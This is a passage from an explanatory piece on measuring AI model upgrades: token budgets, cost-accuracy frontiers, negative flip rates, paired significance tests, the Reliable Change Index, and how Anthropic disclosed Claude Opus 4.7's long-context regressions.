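Even with these budgets, the models did not always reach the limit of what they could do. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. In the institute's earlier data on 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

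Newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. A small budget can therefore make an old and a new version look more alike than they are.

### Who gets the high-budget score

A small token budget can understate a system's capability, but if evaluators use a large one without disclosing it, their results can overstate what users will get. Few customers will use 10 million tokens on one problem, and some will use a product that stops long before that.

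The rule for counting successes can widen this gap. In the runs without feedback, the study would count a success even if a system followed a correct answer with several wrong ones. A user without an answer key would not know which answer to keep. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not change on SWE-bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

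Feedback is realistic when a user can check answers, for example with a test suite for code or a proof checker, but much less realistic for a medical question. An evaluator who allows feedback should say who would provide it in practice.

The best way to avoid both errors is to publish a curve of success against tokens and mark the budget that users normally get. The evaluator can build the curve by running each task once at the largest budget and recording how many tokens the system had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by that point. This works only if the system would behave the same way under the smaller limit, so a few runs at the normal budget are a useful check.

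In the running example, if the developer ran the old version with 1 million tokens per task and the new one with 10 million, the rise from 70% to 74% might come entirely from the extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the same increase in token budget raised scores by almost three times as much without any change to the model. The developer would have to rerun the old version at the larger budget before crediting the new version with the gain.

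### Working out the cost-accuracy frontier

More tokens also cost more money, so the next question is whether the extra accuracy is worth the price. The cost-accuracy frontier is the set of systems that no other system, or mix of systems, beats on both cost and accuracy. Suppose that three systems attempt the same tasks:

| System | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 60% |
| B | $10 | 80% |
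| C | $6 | 68% |

C is off the frontier, even though A solves fewer tasks and B costs more, because a user can do better by mixing A and B. Suppose the user sends five-ninths of the tasks to B and the rest to A, choosing at random. The average cost would be 5/9 × $10 + 4/9 × $1 = $6, the same as C's. The success rate would be 5/9 × 80% + 4/9 × 60%, or about 71%, compared with C's 68%. A user who needs only 68% can get it for $4.60 by sending 40% of the tasks to B and the rest to A.

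The choice between A and B depends on what a solved task is worth. If it is worth V dollars, A yields 0.6V − 1 dollars per task on average and B yields 0.8V − 10, so B is better when V is above $45. C is never the best of the three. Cost per solved task doesn't account for V. It is $1.67 for A and $12.50 for B, so A would look better even to someone willing to pay $100 for each additional solved task.

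A user who can check answers cheaply can do much better than random mixing by trying A first and sending only its failures to B. This costs $1 + 0.4 × $10 = $5 per task if B costs its usual amount on those failures. It solves at least 80% of the tasks, because B attempts every task A fails. The combination matches or beats B at half the price, so B would no longer be on the frontier.

Measurement error can make the frontier uncertain. With only 100 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of four to five percentage points, so an evaluator could not tell whether C was really worse than the mix. C may also have advantages that the graph doesn't show, such as speed or failures that do less harm.

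### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

Kapoor and colleagues worked out this frontier for nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They tested nine models with one or two scaffolds per benchmark, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Their software runs tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours, and it records the tokens and cost of every model call. When they inspected the logs, they found that one scaffold contained actual test examples, so they dropped its results.

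The most expensive models were rarely on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 per million input tokens, was on the frontier for one of the eight benchmarks the team ran it on, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10, was on it for seven of nine. A very cheap system can be on the frontier with a low score, so Gemini wasn't necessarily the more accurate model. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for each benchmark.

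On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, although their scores were only two points apart. Kapoor and colleagues use this to show the effect of scaffolds, but the model changed too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

In the paper's best-known finding, a higher reasoning effort setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons of the same model, scaffold and benchmark. The abstract reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. The count is also only three more than an even split. The result is good evidence that more effort did not reliably help these agents, but weak evidence that it harmed them.

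It does not contradict the AI Security Institute's results either. The institute kept effort high and gave agents more tokens for the whole task, while the leaderboard changed how much the models reasoned at each step. The leaderboard's "high" setting for Claude models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, about a quarter of what the institute allowed. Readers cannot tell these conditions apart if a report lists only "high effort".

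### Dollars, tokens and time

The leaderboard's models date from 2025, but *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) finds similar trade-offs in current ones. The study tested agents that operate a desktop computer using screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It ran 56 configurations on OSWorld, a standard benchmark for such agents, and 21 on its harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. To make times comparable, the study used identical virtual machines and started timing when the agent received its instruction.

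On OSWorld, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matched GPT-6 Astra's best score of 91.6% in almost the same time, for $0.11 per task instead of $0.71. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra at high effort scored 75.0% for $7.39 per task, while Gemini at medium effort scored 59.9% for $2.91. A buyer who relied on OSWorld alone would expect the cheaper model to perform just as well.

The right effort setting also depended on the benchmark. Moving Gemini 3.8 Flash from low to medium effort roughly doubled its cost on OSWorld without raising its score. On OSWorld 2.0, the same change raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%, and moving from medium to high effort added another 0.2 points and raised the cost by 72%.

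Token use can rise while the time taken falls. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, generated about 1,600 tokens per task at low effort and 4,100 at medium, but its average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds because it made fewer mistakes and needed 33 steps instead of 56.

Each unit has a weakness. Dollars show what a buyer pays, but they change whenever the provider changes its prices. Token counts don't depend on prices, but providers count tokens differently and charge very different amounts for them. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when measured by tokens, but for one when measured by dollars. Time matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but it depends on hardware and on how busy the provider's servers are. Kapoor and colleagues did not rank agents by speed, because running many tasks at once could cause delays that ordinary users would not see.

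Prices need a date because they can change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. If B's price fell as much, B would cost $2 per task and beat C on both cost and accuracy without any mixing.

A model can cost more to use even when its price per token falls. Agents repeatedly send the model text that it has already processed, and providers charge a reduced "cache" price for this text. Anthropic cut that price by 75% for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis found that the average cost of a task at maximum effort still rose from $3.14 with Fable 5 to $3.76 with Fable 5.1, because the new model generated about 1.7 times as many tokens. At the next lower effort setting, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task and scored 65 instead of 66.

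The date also helps readers identify the version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5's cost at $2.75 per task in July and $3.14 by September. Fable 5's index score also changed, from 64.9 in June to 62, so the company had probably changed the tasks or how it scored them. If an evaluator publishes separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens, readers can recalculate the cost at current prices, but they still need to know which version of the test produced the counts.

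### What repeated runs cost

The cost of testing also limits how much an evaluator can learn. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1.84 per run on average, but a single evaluation cost from $13 to more than $450, depending on the benchmark. They did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark because they expected that to cost about $20,000. Artificial Analysis paid about $2,200 to run Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, so running it five times would cost about $11,000.

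In the running example, running both versions five times on each of 1,000 tasks takes 10,000 runs, which would cost $10,000 at system A's price and $100,000 at B's. A smaller token budget would reduce the bill, but it could lower the scores and hide the new version's gains. Running each task only once per version would cut the bill by 80%, but the results would be much noisier.

Using fewer tasks also saves money. Aggarwal and colleagues looked for small sets of tasks on which agents' patterns of success resembled those on the full benchmark. They tested the method by leaving out one agent at a time, using the other agents' results to choose tasks, and checking whether the smaller set predicted the omitted agent's score. For OSWorld, 50 of 295 tasks preserved the ranking almost exactly and cut evaluation time by 85%. OSWorld 2.0 needed 52 of its 63 tasks, so the method saved little.

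Using only 50 tasks let the team run GPT-6 Astra five times at low effort, and its score varied by only 1.8 points around an average of 90.8%. That is precise enough to rank systems that are several points apart. So small a set is much less useful for finding what an upgrade has broken, because a random 50 of the 1,000 tasks in the running example would contain, on average, only two of the 40 that the new version lost.

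## Measuring what a new version has lost

In the running example, the new version solved 80 tasks that the old version failed and failed 40 that the old version solved, for a net gain of four points. To report those 40 negative flips, a developer has to decide what to divide them by, and then find out how many are real losses rather than chance.

### One loss, four percentages

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate to describe updates to image classifiers. Their example was photo software whose new version makes fewer mistakes overall but gets some old photos wrong for the first time, which feels like a step backward to the owner. They defined the rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test items. Other researchers have since divided by other totals, sometimes under the same name:

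| Divide the 40 lost tasks by | Result |
|---|---|
| all 1,000 tasks | 4.0% |
| the 700 tasks that the old version solved | 5.7% |
| the 260 tasks that the new version fails | 15.4% |
| the 182 losses to expect if the two versions' failures were unrelated | 22% |

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) brought the measure to language models and also divides by all tasks, as does *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024). *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the tasks that the old model solved. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides by the new model's errors, up to three in ten of which were regressions. Yan and colleagues use the last row's correction to compare models of different accuracy. If the two versions' failures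 were unrelated, the new version would fail 26% of the 700 tasks that the old one solved, or 182. The actual number is usually much lower because two versions tend to fail the same tasks.

The choice of denominator matters most when accuracy is low. Sheng and Lu ran the open models Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Qwen2.5 solved 1,245 of them, and Qwen3 failed 365 of those. That loss is 29.3% of the questions Qwen2.5 solved but 12.2% of all 3,000.

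It is also easy to mix up the denominators. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) write in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* that GPT-5 mini lost 28.0% of the correct judgements that GPT-4o mini had made about search results. But accuracy fell by 20 points on one set of searches and 22 on the other, from an average of about 58%. Losing 28% of 58% would lower accuracy by only about 16 points, so the 28.0% must be a share of all judgements. GPT-5 mini therefore lost about 48% of the judgements that GPT-4o mini had got right.

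In the running example, someone who relies on the old version will find it more useful to know that the new version fails 5.7% of the tasks the old one solved. The share of all tasks is better for comparing losses with gains, since 8.0% gained minus 4.0% lost gives the four-point rise. If a developer publishes all four counts (660, 40, 80 and 220), readers can calculate any of these rates, as well as the 12% churn.

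None of the rates covers changes among the 220 tasks that both versions fail. Echterhoff and colleagues would also count a task on which the new version gives a different wrong answer, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. For summaries and other output scored on a scale, they subtract the old score from the new one on each task, then report how many scores fell and by how much on average. Negative flips can also come from changes outside the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts them after replacing a retriever, the component that finds relevant documents.

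### Why the comparison should be paired

The developer may also want to know whether the overall gain is more than luck. If the two versions had attempted different sets of 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 points.

The four-point gain is then 2.0 standard errors (z = 2.0), barely above the usual threshold of 1.96, which chance alone would exceed 5% of the time. The new version might just have been given easier tasks.

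Because both versions attempted the same tasks, the developer can rule that out by subtracting the results task by task. The difference is +1 on 80 tasks, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 880. The standard error of its average is

√((0.08 + 0.04 − 0.04²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points,

where 0.08 + 0.04 is the churn and 0.04 is the net gain. This raises z to about 3.7 and narrows the 95% interval for the gain from between 0.1 and 7.9 points to between 1.9 and 6.1.

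McNemar's test is a simpler way to get almost the same answer. It leaves out the 880 tasks with unchanged results and compares the split of the other 120 with what a fair coin would produce: (80 − 40) / √120 ≈ 3.7. When only a few tasks changed, it is better to calculate the exact coin-flip probability, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) finds that two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems must differ by 11 points before an unpaired test can separate them. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging reduces prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, but not data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the suite. Wang finds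 that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons.

These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Results on tasks that share a document or a codebase are often correlated, so they provide less information than the number of tasks suggests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation in which ignoring such clusters understated the standard error of a model's score by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. If the paired standard error in the running example were too small by a factor of two, correcting it would lower z from 3.7 to about 1.8.

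Even a valid paired test only compares the number of gains with the number of losses, so z would be zero if the new version had permanently lost 40 tasks and permanently gained 40 others.

### Losses that appear without any change

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 tasks have an 80% chance of success under both versions. On each of these, the chance that the old version succeeds and the new one fails is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. One run of each version will therefore produce about 32 negative flips and 32 gains on these tasks, even though neither version is better at them.

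Suppose also that each version's results on the other 800 tasks never vary between runs. Then only about 8 of the 40 negative flips are real losses, and about 48 of the 80 gains are real. If instead results never varied on any of the 1,000 tasks, all 40 losses would be real. A single run of each version would produce the same table in both cases.

Noise on this scale is realistic. *EUREKA* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft evaluation of 12 models, gave models the same prompts three times with the randomness setting at zero. On a test of following instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro had inconsistent results on 14% of the tasks, while Llama 3.1 70B had none. The standard error of Gemini's average score was still only 0.44 points. Evaluators therefore have to measure the noise for each system and can't assume it is low because the average is steady.

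The easiest check is to run the old version twice and count the tasks whose result changed. For the 200 uncertain tasks above, the count would be about 64, compared with 120 between the old version and the new one, so about half of the changes between versions would be noise.

Retraining a model adds another kind of variation. Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice from different random starting points. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would turn about 5.2% of answers from right to wrong. Xie and colleagues found that changing only the random seed in training did the same to 2.3% to 4.2% of answers on four language tasks. These losses are real for users, because each trained copy keeps making its own mistakes, but they are not evidence that the developer's new data or methods made the system worse.

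To estimate how many of the 40 losses are real, the developer can run both versions several more times on those 40 tasks. In the example with 8 real losses, the old version would succeed in about 84% of the extra runs and the new version in about 64%. Multiplying the difference of 20 percentage points by 40 tasks gives an estimate of 8 real losses.

The developer chose the 40 tasks because the old version succeeded and the new version failed in the original runs, so this calculation must exclude those runs. If both versions succeed on a task 80% of the time, adding the original run to five new ones would raise the old version's average to 83% and lower the new version's to 67%, which would look like a decline.

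Running both versions five more times on each of the 40 tasks takes 400 runs, compared with 10,000 for the whole suite. This shortcut will miss some declines. For example, if a task's success rate fell from 90% to 50% but the new version happened to solve it the first time, the task won't be among the 40.

### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when a patient's questionnaire score improves after therapy, since the score might have changed anyway. In 1991 Jacobson and Truax proposed the Reliable Change Index, which divides the change by the measurement error. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapts the index to language models by treating each test question like a patient and repeated answers like repeated measurements:

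1. Run both versions K times on every task. Let p be the share of runs that succeed.
2. Estimate the reliability r of these shares for each version, by repeatedly splitting the runs into two random halves and checking how well the halves agree. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.
3. Calculate each version's measurement error, SEM = SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of p across tasks.
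4. Combine the two errors: S = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²).
5. For each task, calculate RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S. A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

Cacioli registered the study's plan in advance and used 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions on physics, law, psychology and economics. Four open models with seven or eight billion parameters answered each question ten times, giving 80,000 answers. The models formed two upgrade pairs, Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

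Qwen's accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. It reliably improved on 306 questions (15.3%) and reliably got worse on 254 (12.7%). The other 72% showed no reliable change, mostly because both models always got them right or always got them wrong. Qwen3 did better in physics, psychology and economics, but in law it lost more questions than it gained. The Llama upgrade's net loss was in physics.

Many of Qwen's changes were too large to be noise. Of the 560 questions that changed, half moved by at least 0.9, from almost always wrong to almost always right or the reverse. The average shift was 0.77, so gains and losses together add up to about 430 questions' worth of correct answers. The net gain was only 56 questions' worth, so the losses must have come to nearly 190.

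Sheng and Lu's result supports this estimate. They compared the same two Qwen models on a different selection of MMLU-Pro questions, with one answer per question, and found that the new model had lost 12.2% of them. Both studies therefore found a loss of about one question in eight.

### Testing the index

One weakness of the index is that it uses the same error term for every task, even though results are much noisier for a task that succeeds half the time than for one that almost always succeeds. For the Llama upgrade, S was 0.085, so any shift above 0.167 counted as reliable, which with ten runs means a shift of 0.2 or more. But for a task that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the difference between two sets of ten runs is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.22.

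The threshold should flag an unchanged task about 5% of the time. The binomial distribution gives these rates instead:

| True success rate under both versions | Chance of a "reliable" change |
|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0% |
| 10% or 90% | 24% |
| 20% or 80% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% |

S is too small for most uncertain tasks because it is an average over the whole suite, including the many tasks with no noise at all. A simple repair is to give each task its own standard error,

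√((p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)) / K).

An unchanged task with a 50% success rate would then usually need a shift of about 0.5 to be wrongly counted as changed. Cacioli acknowledges that noise varies with difficulty, but considers the single error term conservative because using separate terms for easy and hard questions revealed even more change. The table shows that the single term is lenient for tasks of medium difficulty. This matters more for Llama, whose shifts were smaller, than for Qwen, whose shifts were mostly large.

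Cacioli also compared the results with chance by randomly swapping the labels "old" and "new" 1,000 times. This appears to test only whether gains and losses are unbalanced, because swapping the labels on a task turns a gain into a loss of the same size and leaves the total number of changed tasks the same. For Qwen's 560 changed tasks, the test would then amount to flipping a fair coin for each one, which gives more than about 299 losses only 5% of the time. This matches Cacioli's published limit of 299. Qwen's 254 losses fall below the limit, but this is no evidence that they are noise, since losses could exceed it only by clearly outnumbering gains. Running the old version ten more times and comparing it with itself would be a better test.

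The Llama counts are inconsistent. Of all 2,000 questions, 220 improved and 206 deteriorated. After Cacioli removed the questions that both models always got right or always got wrong, 321 improved and 270 deteriorated. Removing questions cannot add changes, so either one set of counts is wrong or the two analyses used different thresholds.

The mismatch also undermines Cacioli's conclusion that both gains and losses for Llama exceeded chance. The published limit of 229 fits 426 coin flips, but Cacioli compares it with counts of 321 and 270. Gains and losses cannot both be well above half of their total. The claim that single answers miss 42% of reliably changed questions also rests on the Llama results, so that figure is uncertain. The Qwen counts are safer to cite because the exclusions don't change them.

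Cacioli recommends at least three runs per question. That is enough to tell easy questions from hard ones, but not to show that the new version does worse on a particular question. Even if the old version succeeds on all three runs and the new one fails all three, a standard exact test gives a 10% probability of a split that extreme when nothing has changed.

### Attempts to predict the losses

If developers could predict which tasks a new version will fail that the old version could do, they could send those tasks to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested possible predictors on five updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using six benchmarks. The predictors included each model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. No predictor worked best in every case.

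On MMLU-Pro, scores based on the new model's confidence separated negative flips from preserved successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On HumanEval, the AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 depending on the update. Comparing the two models' probabilities often helped with code and harder mathematics, but not for every update.

These values also depend on knowing which questions the old model got right. Without that knowledge, the AUROC of the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

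Difficulty does not explain the losses either. On MMLU-Pro, questions were more likely to flip if the old model had low confidence on them (AUROC 0.74 to 0.84), but on HumanEval the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.64.

Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three examples, the better signal caught 29% to 40% of the negative flips. Accuracy clearly rose in only one of them, by 1.8 points on HumanEval, because using the old model also gives up some of the new model's gains. That example had 17 negative flips, and Sheng and Lu chose the signal after seeing the results.

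A new version of a model can score much higher overall and still fail questions that the old version solved. Gemma 2 scored 14.2 points higher than its predecessor on MMLU-Pro but failed 24.7% of the questions that its predecessor had solved. An updated version of Mistral's 7B model scored 1.8 points higher than the old one on a mathematics benchmark but failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved.

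Each model answered only once, so some of these losses are probably cases where the old model succeeded by luck. That would help explain why prediction is so difficult, since no signal can predict which successes were due to luck. The models are also much smaller than current leading systems, and most of the signals require access to a model's internal states or probabilities, which outside users of closed models often lack.

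### Newer models as graders

Yu and colleagues studied more recent systems, including five versions of Gemini Flash up to 3.8. For their October 2026 study, they had models grade from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query, and compared the results with human assessors' grades. They kept the prompts the same, so only the model changed. With the UMBRELA prompt, the model grades the passage directly. With EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers a list of questions, and these ratings determine the grade.

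On one set of searches, the share of UMBRELA grades that matched the human ones rose from 42.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 48.3% with version 3.6, then fell to 45.0% with 3.7 and rose to 46.7% with 3.8. The move from 2.5 to 3.5 lost 4.8% of all judgements with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM, so the same model update can lose many more judgements with one prompt than with another. The smallest loss with UMBRELA was 2.3%, between 3.7 and 3.8.

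Some of that 2.3% may be noise. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini runs three times and found that total accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, but *EUREKA*'s results show that individual items can change even when the total is steady. Counting the grades that changed between repeats would show whether noise contributed to the 2.3%.

The study also warns against going back to older, cheaper models. With UMBRELA, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of judgements, while going back lost 21.8%. The 15.1-point difference is the newer model's gain in accuracy, so it is not a separate finding.

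If a language model grades the suite and its provider updates it between the old version's runs and the new version's, the new version can appear to fail tasks the old one passed, even though its output is just as good. Evaluators should keep the old version's outputs and grade both sets with the same version of the grader.

### A procedure for reporting gains and losses

1. Run both versions on the same tasks with the same scaffold, budget and grader, and report any change of scaffold that is part of the upgrade.
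2. Divide the tasks into subgroups before seeing any results. Someone who looks at the 40 lost tasks first can almost always find a category that contains many of them.
3. Decide how many runs each task needs. Five runs per version are enough to detect a fall from always succeeding to never succeeding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 40% on a single task, the evaluator needs about 20 runs per version, and for a fall from 80% to 60% about 80. Small declines are therefore easier to find by pooling the tasks in a subgroup.
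4. Run the old version twice on the whole suite to measure how much churn occurs without an upgrade.
5. Count losses and gains in each subgroup. If nothing has changed, chance should produce about as many of one as of the other, so a clear excess of losses is evidence of a real decline even with one run per version.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons. With 20 independent subgroups and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.
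7. Publish the gains and losses side by side, with the counts and the denominator.

Mandujano Reyes simulated comparisons of four equally good models, and uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time. Among six real models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and 3 did afterwards. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method applies that threshold to the strongest result and progressively looser ones to the rest.

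*EUREKA* reported gains and losses side by side in 2024. One of its tests required models to list books that met certain conditions. When GPT-4o replaced an earlier GPT-4 model, the share of listed books that met the conditions rose on 26.4% of the requests and fell on 17.0%. The lists became more complete on 11.5% of the requests and less complete on 20.1%. A user who needed complete lists would have had reason to keep the old model.

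For the running example, suppose that the developer had divided the suite in advance into five kinds of task, with 200 of each. The last column gives the probability of at least that many losses if each changed task were equally likely to be a gain or a loss:

| Kind of task | Lost | Gained | Net change | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6 | 31 | +25 | over 99% |
| Mathematics | 8 | 24 | +16 | over 99% |
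| Writing | 7 | 22 | +15 | over 99% |
| Research | 9 | 2 | −7 | 3.3% |
| Spreadsheets | 10 | 1 | −9 | 0.6% |
| Total | 40 | 80 | +40 | |

With five comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 1%. The decline in spreadsheet work is significant at that level, so the developer should report it as a regression alongside the four-point gain. The decline in research is significant at an uncorrected 5% threshold but not at 1%. It may still be real, because 11 changed tasks are too few to rule out a moderate decline. The developer can find out by running both versions several more times on all 200 research tasks and analyzing only the new runs.

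## How developers disclose regressions

Once the developer in the running example knows that the new version is worse at spreadsheets, it has to decide where to publish this result. Most customers will see it if it is in the release announcement, but very few will find it in an appendix. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026, is a useful case because some of its regressions were large and Anthropic published them itself.

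### What Opus 4.7 lost

With each model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on capability and safety tests. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026) lists the benchmarks on which Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6, released ten weeks earlier. The table shows the main ones next to two coding results, with the settings from the card:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Settings |
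|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, prompts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens | 91.9% | 59.2% | 4.6 with 64,000 tokens of extended thinking, 4.7 at maximum effort |
| MRCR v2, prompts of 524,000 to 1,024,000 tokens | 78.3% | 32.2% | As above |
| BrowseComp | 83.7% | 79.3% | Limit of 10 million tokens for both; 4.7 with thinking off |
| DeepSearchQA | 91.3% | 89.1% | 4.6 condensed its context at 50,000 tokens, 4.7 at 200,000 |
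| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% | 4.7 averaged over five runs |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 87.6% | 4.7 averaged over five runs |

In MRCR, the model is given a very long conversation with eight similar requests and must return one particular reply, such as the fourth poem on a topic. BrowseComp tests whether the model can find facts that are hard to find on the web, and DeepSearchQA tests whether it can give complete lists of answers.

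The drops on MRCR are far too large to be noise. The BrowseComp loss is smaller but consistent, because Opus 4.7 was also three to four points behind at limits of 1 million and 3 million tokens. The DeepSearchQA loss may be noise, since the two scores have margins of error of 1.6 and 1.8 points.

Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* puts the model at 157 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 156 for its predecessor. A buyer who looked only at this overall score would have missed both an 11-point gain in coding and a 46-point loss in long-context retrieval.

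In the text of its launch post, Anthropic calls Opus 4.7 "a direct upgrade" and mentions neither the MRCR nor the BrowseComp result. The only comment on long contexts comes from a customer who found "the most consistent long-context performance of any model we tested". Another customer reports that Opus 4.7 solved four coding tasks that two earlier Claude models could not, but doesn't say how many tasks the earlier models solved that Opus 4.7 could not. Anthropic does warn about two changes that could break existing work. Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally, so old prompts may give unexpected results, and it splits the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. A document that filled 800,000 tokens could grow to 1.08 million and no longer fit in the model's million-token context.

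### Three readings of the long-context result

The simplest explanation is that Opus 4.7 got worse at telling similar passages apart in a long text. The regression appears at both lengths, and Anthropic reports it plainly in the card.

The two versions may also have run in different modes. Extended thinking let users reserve a fixed number of tokens for reasoning. Opus 4.7 replaced this with adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much it reasons and users can adjust only the general level of effort. The blogger thezvi's understanding, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, is that Opus 4.6 got its score by using a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 does not support. Scores for other developers' models are consistent with this explanation. On the longest prompts, Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%, between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 25.9% and GPT-5.4's 36.6%, and all three were far below Opus 4.6's 78.3%.

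Anyone with access to both models could test this by running Opus 4.6 without the thinking budget. If its score dropped to around 32%, the mode would explain nearly all of the fall. The configured system would still have regressed, because customers could no longer buy the mode that worked.

Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, gave a third explanation on social media, that MRCR is a bad test. He wrote that Anthropic had kept it in the card "for scientific honesty" but was slowly phasing it out. He argued that it relies on piling up distractors, which is not how people use long contexts, and that Anthropic cares more about applying information than finding it. He prefers GraphWalks, which fills the context with a network of linked nodes and asks the model to trace connections through it.

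Cherny's first reason is only partly convincing, because although few people need to find the fourth of eight poems, a lawyer may well need to find the fourth of eight drafts of the same clause. The criticism also doesn't apply to BrowseComp, where Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 made better use of additional tokens and suggested that users try both models on their own work.

The change of mode is probably a large part of the explanation, given how far Opus 4.6 was ahead of every other model. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how large without results for both versions in matching modes. Until someone publishes such results, a company that searches long documents has good reason to test both versions before switching.

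### Retiring a test

Developers sometimes have to drop a test because its answers have leaked, its grader is faulty, or its tasks no longer resemble what users do. But they are most likely to notice these faults after a disappointing result, and dropping the test then removes the evidence of the regression.

If the developer in the running example decides that its 200 spreadsheet tasks are unrealistic and drops them, the remaining 800 tasks have 79 gains and 30 losses. The headline rise grows from 4 points to 6.1, and the only statistically significant regression disappears from the report. The developer may be right about the spreadsheet tasks, but readers can't tell whether it is.

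In Anthropic's favour, it published the MRCR scores when it could have left them out. Cherny also pointed out that the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, had already used GraphWalks instead of MRCR. But that card came out only about a week before Opus 4.7, so the order of publication does not show that Anthropic chose GraphWalks before it knew the MRCR results.

A rule fixed in advance would remove most of the doubt:

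1. Announce the retirement and the reason for it before testing the next version.
2. For the next three releases, run the old test and its replacement on both the new version and its predecessor, with the same settings.
3. Publish all four scores each time, and mark the old test as "retiring" so that readers give it less weight.
4. Keep the tasks and outputs afterwards, so that others can settle a later dispute.

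An overlap of three releases is a compromise. Anthropic's Opus line went from 4.6 to 5 in three steps between February and July 2026, so the overlap would last about half a year. At Opus 4.7's launch price of $5 per million input tokens, running 100 prompts of a million tokens each on two versions would cost only $1,000 plus the price of the answers.

A test on which every model scores close to 100% can no longer show progress, but it is well suited to detecting regressions because almost any fall in score stands out. It therefore makes sense to move the test to a separate set of regression checks rather than retire it.

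The replacement should also be at least as easy to check as the original. Opus 4.7 scored 58.6% and 75.1% on the two parts of GraphWalks with the longest prompts, but about half of those prompts are longer than outside customers can submit, so customers cannot reproduce the result.

### Tests built from the old version's failures

The choice of tasks can hide a regression even when the developer keeps every test. Safety teams often collect cases in which an existing model misbehaved and then run the new model on them. This is a good way to check whether old problems have gone away, but it can easily miss new ones. In the running example, rerunning only the 300 tasks that the old version failed would show 80 gains and no losses.

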